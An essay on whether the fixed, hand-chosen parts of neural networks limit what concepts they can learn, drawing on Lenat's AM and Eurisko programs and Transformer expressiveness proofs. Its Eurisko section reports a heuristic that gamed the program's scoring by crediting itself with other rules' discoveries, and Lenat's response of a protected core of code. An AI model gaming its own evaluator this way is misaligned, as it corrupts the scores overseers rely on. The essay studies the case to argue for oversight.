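# Architectures, tokenizers, objectives and optimizers as the hand-chosen primitives of neural systems

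## AM's dependence on LISP and the hand-chosen parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, and in the process the network develops internal patterns that respond to features of its data, such as edges in a photograph or the subject of a sentence. People do not write these learned concepts by hand, but they usually choose the architecture (the pattern of operations that turns input into output), the tokenizer (the procedure that cuts text into units), the objective (the quantity that training lowers or raises) and the optimizer (the rule that changes the weights).

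The choice of architecture, tokenizer, objective and optimizer may limit what a network can learn. This is more worrying when developers use a system's own output to improve it or its successor, because a limit in a fixed part would survive every round of improvement. The usual example is AM, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1976 as a doctoral student at Stanford University. AM started from elementary set theory and arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, but then its progress stalled. Lenat later concluded that much of AM's success, as well as its later trouble, came from LISP, the programming language in which it stored its concepts. Whether an architecture or a tokenizer could affect a network in the same way depends on exactly how LISP affected AM.

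### How AM worked

*AM* (Lenat, 1976) started with 115 concepts, including union, deletion and equality. It stored each concept as a record with about 25 fields, which Lenat called facets, such as definition, examples, generalizations and worth. Most fields were blank at first, and AM worked by filling them in. The definition field held a short LISP program that took a candidate object and returned True or False. The definition of "set of sets" checked that the object was a set and that all its members were sets. LISP, which John McCarthy designed in the late 1950s, writes programs as lists, so one LISP program can take another apart and change it like any other data.

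AM used about 250 hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb. Each was an if-then rule whose then-part could add a task to an agenda, create a new concept, or change an entry in a field of an existing concept. When a function sometimes gave an extreme output, one heuristic made a new concept from the inputs that led to it. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, this heuristic picked out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

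AM chose its next task by arithmetic. Every task carried one or more reasons, and the heuristic that proposed the task rated each reason by a small formula that Lenat had written for that heuristic. AM then combined the ratings R₁, R₂ and so on into one priority:

priority = min(1, √(R₁² + R₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2 A + 0.3 F + 0.5 C)

Here A, F and C are the worths of the action, the field and the concept involved. In Lenat's example, the task "check examples of primes" has four reasons rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which make the first factor 0.648. The worths are 100, 700 and 800, which make the second factor 630, so the priority is 408 out of 1,000. Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess and thought its exact form unimportant. But AM could not write new formulas for rating its reasons, so Lenat still largely determined what counted as interesting.

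### From equal lists to numbers

One of AM's starting concepts was a test of whether two lists are equal. To collect examples, AM ran the test on random pairs of lists. In the example in Lenat's thesis, AM tried 244 pairs and only two were equal. One of AM's heuristics proposed a weaker version of any test that succeeded occasionally, but fewer than five times for every hundred failures. Here the heuristic added the task "fill in generalizations of list-equality" to the agenda, and rated the reason for the task at three times the ratio of failures to successes (3 × 242/2 = 363).

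*Traces of AM in Action* (1976), an appendix to the thesis, sets out the definition that AM then changed. In LISP, CAR fetches the first element of a list and CDR fetches the rest. An atom is an item that is not a list, such as the letter a. The test works its way down two lists by calling itself:

```
EQUAL(x, y):
  same atom?                  -> True
  x or y not a list?          -> False
  both lists empty?           -> True
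  just one list empty?        -> False
  otherwise                   -> EQUAL(CAR x, CAR y) AND EQUAL(CDR x, CDR y)
```

AM's heuristics first suggested loosening the early lines, which produced only tests that always returned True or behaved just like the original. Another heuristic suggested loosening the last line, which joins two conditions with AND. One way to weaken such a line is to delete one condition, provided that the other still calls the test itself. Deleting the comparison of first elements left a last line in which the test just calls itself on CDR x and CDR y.

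Given the lists (a b c) and (d e f), the original test compares a with d and returns False. The shortened test skips that comparison, moves on to (b c) and (e f), then to (c) and (f), then to two empty lists, and returns True. Given (a b c) and (d e), it arrives at (c) and an empty list, and returns False. So the shortened test checks whether two lists have the same number of elements, although no part of it refers to number. The user renamed it "Same-length". AM also tried the opposite deletion, which gave a test that compares only first elements, but made little use of it.

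Same-length succeeded on about a tenth of random pairs, often enough for AM to try another hand-written operation on it, CANONIZE. This operation searches for a standard form, a function f such that x and y have the same length exactly when f(x) and f(y) are equal. AM found by experiment that reordering a list's elements did not change the outcome of Same-length but adding repeated elements did, so the standard form had to be a bag, a collection in which order does not matter and repeats count. The test did not depend on what the elements were, so f could replace each one with the same symbol, T, turning any list of three things into (T T T).

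The user named these bags of Ts "numbers". Pooling (T T T) with (T T) gives (T T T T T), which is 3 + 2 = 5 in tally notation. AM went on to multiplication, factoring and primes, and to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM made the step from lists to numbers only once. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traced this to CANONIZE itself, which recognised only a handful of ways of altering a list and had nothing to work on once its objects were bags of identical symbols.

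### Why the edits worked on mathematics

*Traces of AM in Action* and Lenat's other accounts contain many more cases in which a small mechanical edit to a program turned one mathematical idea into another.

| Edit to the definition | Starting concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one of two conditions | Equal lists | Lists of the same length |
| Make both inputs the same | Multiplication | Squaring |
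| Replace "set" by "list" throughout | Set of sets | List of lists |
| Restrict the allowed inputs and outputs to primes | Addition | Pairs of primes that differ by 2 |
| Feed one program's output into another | Equality test, set insertion | Tests whether x equals y, then inserts the word True or False into z |

The last row is a dud, and AM produced many. *Evaluating AM* (1978), Lenat's own assessment, counts about 200 new concepts. Around 130 were defensible things to have looked at, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other sixty or seventy new concepts were "real losers". Lenat was judging his own program, but two defensible results in three is still a lot for edits that took no account of what the programs meant.

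Lenat first blamed AM's stalled progress on its heuristics. They came from set theory and became less useful as AM moved on to numbers and divisibility, and AM had no good way to write new ones. In 1976 he began trying what looked like an easy fix, which was to treat heuristics as another subject, store them as concepts, and let AM's methods invent new ones. The results were repeatedly terrible.

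In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat gave a different account of both AM's success and its failure. He argued that AM had really explored short LISP programs rather than mathematical concepts. The two happened to correspond closely, because McCarthy had built LISP on mathematical foundations and common mathematical functions are short in it. This gave AM a high "hit rate", Lenat's term for the share of small changes that yield something useful. An edit changes only a line or so, which is enough to substantially alter the meaning of a two-line definition. If useful concepts are also short, blind edits will often find them. As AM built concepts on top of concepts, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the hit rate fell.

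Many heuristics, by contrast, had an if-part or then-part more than a page long, written in LISP, which was not designed for stating rules of thumb. The edits that had turned equality into same-length almost always made a working heuristic useless or harmful.

Lenat and John Seely Brown took up the argument in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983). In a 1984 journal article, they asked where the meaning of AM's concepts lies and gave representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories. Haase, who was rebuilding Lenat's later program at MIT, used "tightness" in *Discovery Systems* (1986) to mean that small steps in a notation correspond to meaningful steps in what it describes. He thought Lenat and Brown's explanation was correct but incomplete. Ritchie and Hanna, in *AM* (1984), found the program's techniques too obscure to build on.

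The explanation is plausible, but it came after the fact. Lenat conceded that it was circular to explain AM and its successor by criteria drawn from experience with those same two programs. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that no one had done follow-up studies of why AM succeeded and failed. An obvious study would have been to store the same 115 concepts in a language less suited to mathematics and count the successes.

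### Eurisko's slots

The nearest thing to such a test is Eurisko, AM's successor. Lenat responded to the low hit rate on heuristics by changing the language in which the program stated them. Many heuristics, for example, ended by printing something, so he defined a new field, or "slot", called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands into it, and dropped the details they all shared. He did the same for one category of test or action after another, eventually splitting the old if-part and then-part into dozens of specialised slots.

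The average piece of LISP in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the old edits again produced a high percentage of useful heuristics. The edits worked better partly because the pieces were smaller and partly because each slot had a known purpose and a standard format, so an edit within a slot usually left something of the right type. Lenat describes the new language as having ties to its subject "engineered into" it, as McCarthy had done for mathematics with LISP.

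Eurisko did some of the engineering itself, defining on average one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting, including 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot. Lenat admits that none of those heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives a general recipe for discovery that includes changing the representation on rare occasions.

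It is hard to say how much of the recovered hit rate is due to the program. Eurisko is best known for designing the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. During that work, Lenat reviewed its output about every twelve hours of machine time, threw out heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded the good ones. He credited the victory 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

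Edits to the program's own machinery went much worse. Lenat had stored the main control loop (select a task, carry it out, review the result) in the same editable form as everything else so that Eurisko could improve it. Letting it do so "has always resulted in bugs", which Lenat attributed to an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning. Eurisko improved its own code in a few places by replacing a slow equality test with a faster, stricter one, but most such replacements broke something. Lenat compared a large program to a structure of thousands of pieces in unstable equilibrium, which a random push usually topples.

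Eurisko's access to its own scoring caused a different problem. One early heuristic rose almost to the maximum worth of 1,000, and Lenat could not see why. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever some rule made a valuable conjecture. Because the heuristics could reach any safeguard written in ordinary Eurisko code, Lenat eventually protected a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

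### The hand-chosen parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and training one involves all four hand-chosen parts. The sentence "Seven plus five is twelve" can serve as an example.

The tokenizer first cuts the sentence into units called tokens, perhaps "Seven", "plus", "five", "is", "twelve" and the full stop, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Developers normally build the vocabulary before training starts, by counting which strings of characters occur often in a large sample of text. With a different vocabulary, the tokenizer might cut "twelve" into "twel" and "ve", and the model would then have to produce the answer in two steps.

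The architecture determines what happens to those numbers. Most current language models use the Transformer, a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from earlier positions and then transforms the result. The weights determine which information is used and how it is transformed. Finally, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

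The objective turns the prediction into a score. In the main phase of training, the score is a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. If the network gave "twelve" a probability of 0.2 after "Seven plus five is", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be about 0.7, and at certainty it would be zero. Developers often add a second phase in which the score is a reward, such as one point for each correct answer to a mathematics problem, and training raises the score instead of lowering it.

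The optimizer then changes the weights. For each weight w, the computer works out the gradient g, which is how fast the loss rises as w rises. The simplest optimizer sets

w ← w − ηg

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that developers choose. A popular alternative, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and uses them to give every weight its own step size. Training repeats the cycle over enormous quantities of text.

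Self-improvement loops usually leave the tokenizer, architecture, objective and optimizer unchanged, although researchers have also automated the choice of these parts. In a simple loop, a model writes many solutions to arithmetic problems, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the developers train the model further on those. The improved model writes better solutions, and the cycle repeats. Each round changes the training data and the weights. Other loops change the code around the model, with an AI agent rewriting its own instructions, its tools, or the scripts that control when the model runs.

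LISP was the notation in which AM held its concepts, and the architecture and tokenizer share this role in a neural network. AM's repertoire of edits corresponds to the optimizer, and Lenat's rating formulas correspond to the objective. AM made an edit and found out afterwards whether the result was any good, whereas an optimizer uses the gradient to pick the direction of the change, so a sufficiently small step nearly always lowers the loss on the examples at hand. This high success rate does not show that the network is learning useful concepts, since it can also lower its loss by memorising.

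### Expressive, learning and cost limits

The claim that a representation limits what a system can learn has three possible meanings, and AM's same-length test helps to separate them. In a neural version of the test, a network would read two lists and report whether they are equally long.

An expressive limit means that no setting of the weights computes the concept for inputs of every length. Suppose the network reads from left to right and its memory can take only k distinct states. There are k + 1 possible lengths from 0 to k, so first lists of two different lengths, m and n, must leave the memory in the same state. The network will then answer the same way in both cases, whatever second list follows, and when the second list has m elements, one of those answers is wrong. The limit holds only if lists can be of any length, because a large enough network could store all the answers for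 lists up to some fixed size.

A network has a learning limit when some setting of its weights computes the concept but training does not find it. For example, a network whose weights could be set to count correctly might be trained only on lists of up to ten elements and learn a rule that works for those but fails on lists of eleven.

Some design choices let training find the concept, but only with more data or computing than another design would need. For example, if a tokenizer sometimes merges two neighbouring elements into one token, the network might still learn to compare lengths, but only after many more examples.

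AM's trouble did not come from a limit on what LISP can express. LISP is universal, meaning that, given enough memory and time, it can express any function that any computer can compute. AM's late, half-page definitions were valid LISP, and so were the page-long heuristics that the edits kept ruining. Eurisko is stronger evidence. It spread the information in the old lumps of LISP across slots, which brought the hit rate back up without increasing what a program could express.

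Whether AM's dependence on LISP limits what it can learn or only how quickly it learns depends on how much computing is available. Haase pointed out that multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts and the divisors function only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both. But with a hundred possible edits at each step, there are ten billion five-edit sequences to try. On a 1976 computer, a search that rarely succeeds is hardly different from one that cannot succeed. With unlimited computing the difference matters, because a program that tries every LISP expression in order of length will eventually write down any definition LISP can express. Gradient training has no such guarantee, because it moves the weights downhill from their starting point, and more computing alone doesn't take them to a setting that the slope leads away from.

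## The view that the hand-chosen parts limit which concepts can form

AI systems are good at finding solutions once people have supplied the concepts, the allowed form of an answer and a test for judging it. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call these together a frame and argue that the deepest discoveries change the frame. Negative numbers, for example, gave meaning to subtractions that had none before. In July 2026, Cao and Yang judged that no general AI system clearly changed its own frame.

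For a language model, the frame would include the tokenizer's vocabulary and the objective. Cao and Yang write at length about the objective and the lack of anywhere to keep new concepts, but say little about tokenizers or optimizers, so applying their argument to all four hand-chosen parts extends it.

### The vocabulary gap

A primitive is a basic unit from which a system builds its solutions, such as a function in a program library or a definition in mathematics. Cao and Yang use "vocabulary gap" to mean the difficulty of inventing and keeping new primitives, as opposed to recombining old ones. They imagine a model that has never encountered mathematics and sees five apples, seven chairs and three people. They claim that no current system would form the concept of number from these examples and reuse it elsewhere, but they report no experiment. Lenat's program AM did something similar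 with lists, but only because he had given it an operation that looked for standard forms.

Inventing primitives is easy if they don't have to be any good, so Cao and Yang set two conditions. Let F be a family of tasks, and let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search can find within a fixed budget. If the search finds nothing, L(f) is infinite. Let L′(f) be the same quantity after adding a new primitive π, whose own definition has length L(π). The primitive is useful if it meets both conditions:

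- Amortized compression: L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), summing over the tasks in F. The primitive saves more than it costs to define.
- Feasibility extension: for some tasks in F, L(f) is infinite but L′(f) is finite. The search can now solve something that it could not solve before.

Suppose a small programming language has addition and loops but no multiplication, and a search can find programs of up to 20 symbols. The table gives made-up program lengths for four tasks and for two candidate primitives.

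| | Original language | With "multiply" | With "double" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a rectangle | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Price of several tickets plus a booking fee | 14 | 5 | 14 |
| Twice a number, plus one | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Definition of the new primitive | – | 14 | 5 |
| Total so far | 31 | 27 | 35 |
| Volume of a box | not found | 5 | not found |

Defining "multiply" takes 14 symbols and saves 18, and it makes the program for the volume of a box short enough to find. It would not have been worth defining for the rectangle alone, because the 14-symbol definition plus the 3-symbol program that uses it is longer than the 12-symbol program without it. Defining "double" takes 5 symbols and saves only 1, and the volume program is still too long to find.

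The totals leave out the volume task because Cao and Yang's inequality sums over the whole family, so a single unsolved task makes the old total infinite. Any primitive that made every task solvable would then pass the compression test, even if its definition were a million symbols long. If one task remained unsolvable, both totals would be infinite and no primitive could pass. Counting only the tasks that the search can solve both before and after the primitive is added avoids these problems and seems to be in the spirit of the condition.

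"Multiply" also has a definition in the original language, so replacing the word with its definition turns any program that uses it into a longer one that does the same thing. Adding a primitive of this kind never lets the language express anything new. If the volume program takes 24 symbols without "multiply", a search with a budget of 30 symbols would have found it. The vocabulary gap, at least as Cao and Yang formalize it, therefore limits what a search can reach with given resources, much like AM's trouble with LISP.

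Adding a symbol could still determine what a system ever discovers, because it can shorten the search. With ten symbols, there are 10²⁴ strings of length 24 to try. If adding "multiply" as an eleventh symbol shortens the expression to five symbols, there are only about 160,000. Cao and Yang also have in mind new measurements, which their formula does not cover. These can bring in information that no rewriting of the old vocabulary would recover.

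Some programs already extend their own vocabulary. DreamCoder, which writes short programs, solves a batch of tasks, picks out fragments that recur in its solutions and adds them to its library as reusable functions. Cao and Yang accept this as a limited case, since people still supply the formal language, the tasks and the test of success.

### The verifier gap

Defining "double" adds more symbols than it saves on the tasks in the table, but this might change with next year's tasks. Each further program that needs doubling would save one symbol, so five more would offset the length of the definition. Deciding today whether to keep "double" therefore means guessing how many future programs will need it.

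Cao and Yang call the difficulty of judging a new primitive the verifier gap. Sometimes the standard is clear but the answer takes years, as with a drug trial. A concept is harder to judge when its value depends on questions that nobody can yet pose. Entropy, for example, mattered because of the theories and machines that people later built with it, not because it improved a score that physicists already had.

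This is a problem for Cao and Yang's own proposal. They suggest that a system store new primitives and retain those that meet the compression and feasibility conditions, but those conditions require a known family of tasks. A system that applied them strictly would discard a concept like entropy early on. As partial answers, they suggest letting a population of exploring systems keep apparently useless concepts for a while, and using easily computed stand-ins for value, such as how much a hypothesis shortens the description of the data.

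A system can game an evaluator that stands in for real outcomes. Cao and Yang treat Eurisko as an early attempt at an evaluator that extends itself, because its heuristics could revise the heuristics that judged what was worth pursuing. Their example of such gaming is the heuristic that credited itself with other rules' discoveries. They conclude that a system must keep correcting its evaluator against real outcomes, and trust the outcomes when the two disagree.

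Lenat's remedy was to protect Eurisko's scoring with a small core of code that only he could change. One program from the early 1980s can't show whether every self-improving system needs such a core, but it suggests that a hand-chosen objective can protect a system as well as limit it. Cao and Yang come close to accepting this when they warn that a system able to revise its own evaluators could drift from its original goals. They want human oversight and limits on self-modification from the start.

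### What next-token prediction rewards

Cao and Yang describe thinking as a series of steps, each of which changes a system's representation R to reduce its mismatch with a target G. Some steps rearrange what is already in R, while others, such as forming a concept, add to it.

In next-token prediction, R is the model's representation of the text so far, and G is the token that actually comes next, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The mismatch between them is the usual loss. Cao and Yang set the step itself to the identity, which leaves the frame unchanged. The loss rewards abstraction only when it happens to improve prediction. It does not reward a model for detecting that its vocabulary is inadequate, or for forming a concept that will become useful much later.

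The identity describes a single prediction fairly well but describes training poorly, since new internal features appear during training whenever they help lower the loss. Cao and Yang grant that models form concepts this way but say the concepts are inherited from the training data. The disagreement is then over whether pressure to predict can produce a concept that nobody has already used in writing, and experiments that vary the objective could test this.

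Cao and Yang's point about data is easier to accept. Most text uses finished concepts. A textbook applies eigenvalues to one problem after another but rarely shows how confused people were before they had the concept. Cao and Yang would train models on records of the whole process of forming a concept, including the problems that were hard to solve with the old concepts, the new definition, and the later problems that it made easy.

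They also point out that a model can form a useful abstraction during a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. They propose saving these abstractions in a lasting store, then training the model further to move the most useful ones into its weights. This weakness has more to do with how developers run a model than with its architecture or objective. Repeatedly training a model on its own checked solutions might already fix part of it, because this training can build any trick that the good solutions share into the weights.

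### Rival explanations of AM

Cao and Yang also use AM as a warning. They accept Lenat and Brown's explanation that much of AM's apparent creativity came from its encoding. They therefore want a test that does not depend on an observer's impression, such as removing a new primitive and checking whether performance falls. Other researchers disputed Lenat and Brown's explanation.

Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, offered a "pet hypothesis" that contradicted it. He suggested that AM succeeded because its operators for creating concepts generated a space dense in interesting mathematics. If so, the heuristics hardly mattered, and trying every combination would have taken only polynomially more computation. LISP hardly mattered either, because AM very rarely used mutation, which alters the inside of a definition.

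Several of AM's edits give this some support. Edits that supply the same number twice, restrict the inputs to primes or feed one program's output into another would work in any language, because they do not require looking inside any program.

Some experimental evidence also came from Wei-Min Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University. He had written a set of operators and applied them by brute force, without manipulating the internal form of the starting concepts. This was enough to rediscover addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, squares, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and several other operations. Most of these are closely related. Multiplication is repeated addition, exponentiation is repeated multiplication, and subtraction, division and logarithms are their inverses, so a few general operators could plausibly produce the whole list.

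But AM got from the concept of equal lists to that of lists of the same length by deleting part of a definition, and all of its arithmetic came after that edit, so even a rare mutation can be indispensable.

Michael Sims and John Bresina suspected another dependence while working at NASA. They wanted a program to rediscover the definition of multiplication for Conway numbers, which include the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. John Conway had needed several weeks of hard thought to find it. Shen's operators looked like the obvious method, but in *Purposive Discovery of Operators* (1992), Sims and Bresina came to believe that these operators work only if the computer stores each number as a bag of Ts. They thought the same was true of AM, but said they had no proof.

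Addition illustrates the view that hand-chosen parts limit which concepts can form. If each number is a bag containing that many Ts, joining two bags adds the numbers, whereas joining the digits 3 and 2 gives 32. A system can therefore discover addition by joining only if its numbers are already represented as bags. This representation is impractical for large numbers, since a billion would need a billion Ts.

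Sims and Bresina gave their program the purpose of the operation, which was that multiplication of Conway numbers had to agree with ordinary multiplication on the integers. The program generated pieces of a definition in order of complexity and threw out any piece that broke this rule on an example. It found the right definition in about an hour, after testing 3,468 candidates. Sims and Bresina no longer needed a convenient representation, but they had to know in advance what a correct answer must do, which in Cao and Yang's terms means they supplied a verifier.

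If Dietterich is right, the analogy between LISP and a network's architecture is weaker but still partly holds. Somebody chose AM's operators and starting concepts, and those choices made the space dense. Their closest neural counterparts are the operations an architecture provides for combining features, which would matter more than the notation. Notation still matters somewhat, though, because in Sims and Bresina's result the same operators yield addition with one way of writing numbers and nonsense with another.

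Dietterich's hypothesis also does little to explain how a program would recognise a good concept among thousands. Haase had raised this problem a year earlier. He thought AM's achievement with primes was to define them and identify them as interesting. An exhaustive search would have generated the divisors function, but without the concepts AM had formed on the way, there would have been no reason to single it out.

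Lenat changed his mind again. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) attributed the ultimate limit of AM and Eurisko to the lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality", the everyday knowledge that people share. They now played down both computing time and the need to learn new representations. They argued that a program that meets something unexpected must be able to fall back on general knowledge or draw analogies with distant subjects.

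On this account, the analogy with neural networks mostly fails, because a language model learns much common knowledge from its training text and so would not share AM's main handicap, whatever its architecture. But the account explains AM's stall better than its success. As Dietterich pointed out, AM reached prime numbers while knowing nothing about the everyday world. Missing common sense also poorly explains why small edits to page-long heuristics nearly always broke them.

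Ritchie and Hanna raised a problem for all of these explanations, since it is hard to say why a program worked if its workings are obscure. Lenat conceded some sloppiness in the thesis and agreed with their general point about how AI researchers report their work. The thesis lists over 240 heuristics, but he said that the program had about 150, some of them very big, because he had coded several together. He also said that the techniques they had criticized as obscure were at the heart of how AM worked. These techniques wrote and tested tiny LISP programs, which he called a fundamental source of AM's power.

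By 1991 very little work had built on AM, and Ritchie (1991), in *Learning from AM*, thought the whole field could learn from the difficulty of replicating or extending it. The first version of Cyrano, Haase's rebuilt discovery program, reproduced about half of AM's reported performance. Without the follow-up studies that Dietterich called for, we can use AM to guess where a neural network might run into trouble, but it is weak evidence that a network will.

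### Closure, and whether weights have it

During this period, Haase argued that a discovery program will halt unless it can use the concepts it forms as inputs to the process that formed them, a property he called closure. His argument does not depend on which explanation of AM is right.

Suppose a program starts with AM's 115 concepts and has one way of combining any two of them. It can make 115², or 13,225, new definitions. If it cannot combine the results further, it can make no others. If it can, the next round starts with 13,340 concepts and offers nearly 178 million combinations. The program will not run out of new definitions, but it has to choose among them.

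Some of AM's rules were closed, meaning they could be applied to their own output. One restricted an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs, which produced another operation that the same rule could restrict again. CANONIZE, the rule that took AM from lists to numbers, was not closed. It could not work on the bags of Ts it produced, so it had no further use after succeeding once.

Haase also objected that CANONIZE never created the class of all lists with five elements. It created a single object, (T T T T T), and Lenat supplied the connection to the class by calling the object a number. In the newer version of Cyrano, Haase replaced CANONIZE with an operation that builds the class itself. The class is then an ordinary concept that the program can sort into larger classes, for instance by remainder after division. Haase expected Cyrano to do this sorting, but in 1987 it had not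 yet done so.

By this definition, the weights of a neural network do much better than CANONIZE. Most Transformers pass a list of numbers, x, from layer to layer, and each layer adds its own contribution:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + fₙ(xₙ)

Here fₙ is the computation that layer n performs. Its input and output have the same format, so a later layer can use what an earlier one has computed. If an early layer marks "Seven" and "five" as quantities, a later one can use the marks to add them. The optimizer also remains useful because it computes gradients the same way whether the weights encode simple or elaborate features, and each new round of training starts from the features the previous round produced.

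Haase's complaint about naming still applies to people who study networks. Someone who finds an internal pattern that responds to quantities and labels it "number" is doing what Lenat did. The pattern works as a concept of number only if the rest of the network uses it as one.

Developers also fix the number of layers, which limits how many features a network can build on top of one another in a single pass. A feature that first appears in the last layer is not available to the third. The model can get around this by writing out an intermediate result and reading it back, but it has to express that result in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary. Training could also rebuild the feature in an earlier layer, though the optimizer will do so only if this lowers the loss.

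Closure doesn't guarantee progress, because a program can take its own concepts as inputs forever and still produce mostly dead ends. Haase therefore also required the representation to stay tight, so that small changes keep producing meaningful results over many generations. We can't tell from the format of a Transformer's layers whether its features meet this requirement.

Ordinary training changes a network's weights but not its hand-chosen parts. Forming a new concept therefore does not give the network a token for it, a layer suited to it or an objective that rewards its use. Developers can add these between training runs, and an automated search might add them without a developer's help.

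## The view that the hand-chosen parts affect cost more than reach

Fixed hand-chosen parts may matter little if they are general enough. On this view, a large Transformer can form nearly any concept, and a poor tokenizer or an awkward layer design makes training less efficient but puts few concepts out of its reach. The argument starts with theorems about what networks can compute.

### Approximating any function

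Universal approximation means that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided that the function has a fixed number of inputs within a fixed range. The construction is easy to see with one input. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Three copies of it make a tent:

tent(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

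This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, and is zero everywhere else. By placing narrow tents side by side and giving each its own height, a network can draw a join-the-dots version of any curve. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) collect methods for writing algorithms directly into a Transformer's weights. They note that a feed-forward layer, the part that transforms each position separately, can exactly reproduce any join-the-dots curve with finitely many pieces.

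The grid grows quickly with the number of inputs. With ten points along each of 20 inputs, it has 10²⁰ points. The theorem also covers only what a network can represent. Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats training as a separate question.

### Computing anything by writing out the steps

Universal approximation does not cover text, because text can be any length. A Transformer can get around its fixed number of layers by writing out intermediate results, often called a "chain of thought". With T intermediate tokens, it can do about T operations in sequence, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains.

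With enough intermediate tokens, a Transformer can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer that can compute anything any other computer can. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. In the usual proof, the Transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To produce the next token, the Transformer adds up the moves so far to find the head's position, looks back to the last token that recorded a write to that cell, and applies the rules to the symbol there.

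The counting is awkward because attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, produces averages. A count of 2 appears as 2/5 at the fifth token but as 2/9 at the ninth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solved this with normalization, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed length. The pairs (2/5, 1/5) and (2/9, 1/9) both point in the direction (2, 1), so rescaling makes them identical.

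Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that, without chain-of-thought tokens, a Transformer cannot simulate every finite-state machine (a device with a fixed number of memory states) on inputs of arbitrary length, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. It can if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input length. If the number can grow as any fixed power of the input length, Transformers solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little, and they could not name a concrete problem it would help with.

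These proofs assume an idealized network. Merrill and Sabharwal let it store numbers with more digits as the computation gets longer, whereas real models round to 16 bits or fewer. They also use hard attention, which gives weight only to the best-matching tokens, instead of the softmax attention in real models, which gives every token some weight. Later proofs relax some of these assumptions but have other drawbacks. Below, t is the number of steps the Turing machine takes and s is the number of tape cells it uses.

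| Proof | Precision | Network size | Tokens written | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | grows with log t | fixed | proportional to t | hard |
| Li and Wang (2025) | fixed | fixed | t × sᶜ, for any small c > 0 | hard |
| Jiang and colleagues (2025) | grows with t | fixed | exponential in t | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) | grows with log log t | depth and width grow with log t | proportional to t | softmax |

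In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang simulate a Turing machine using a context window only one token longer than the tape. Their earlier construction wrote about s tokens per step, where s is the tape length, which is impractical for long computations. The new one writes about sᶜ tokens per step, with c = 6k/K, where k is the number of tapes and K is the number of attention heads multiplied by the number of layers. With two tapes and K = 6,000, a plausible value for a modern model, c is 0.002, so even a tape of 2⁵⁰⁰ cells adds only a factor of 2 per step, apart from constants.

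*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* gives the first proof of Turing completeness for softmax attention. Jiang and colleagues use a small programming language whose programs can be converted into Transformers. These programs cannot recognize palindromes unless the network receives information about how far apart tokens are, which also makes the language Turing-complete. Developers choose how a network represents position, so a hand-chosen part determines what this method can express.

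Brösamle and Eckstein come closest to real models in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, while the same kind of rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths even with 32 bits. They also compiled Turing machines into working Transformers and checked the results on random Turing machines. A longer computation needs a slightly bigger network, so no single network in their construction is universal.

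Even the efficient constructions compute slowly. A program that takes a billion steps would need at least a billion tokens, which a model writing 100 tokens a second would take almost four months to produce.

### LISP was universal too

An obvious objection is that AM stalled even though LISP is universal. The Transformer theorems show only that suitable weights exist, with different weights for each Turing machine, and training has to find them.

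*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares what a network can represent with what training finds. It uses neural compilation, which turns a program into weights without training and so proves that suitable weights exist. It reports that ordinary training fails to find such programs for some relatively simple problems, and that it learns shallow parallel algorithms more easily than deep sequential ones. Even in a universal architecture, some solutions are easier to express than others. Lenat made a similar point about LISP.

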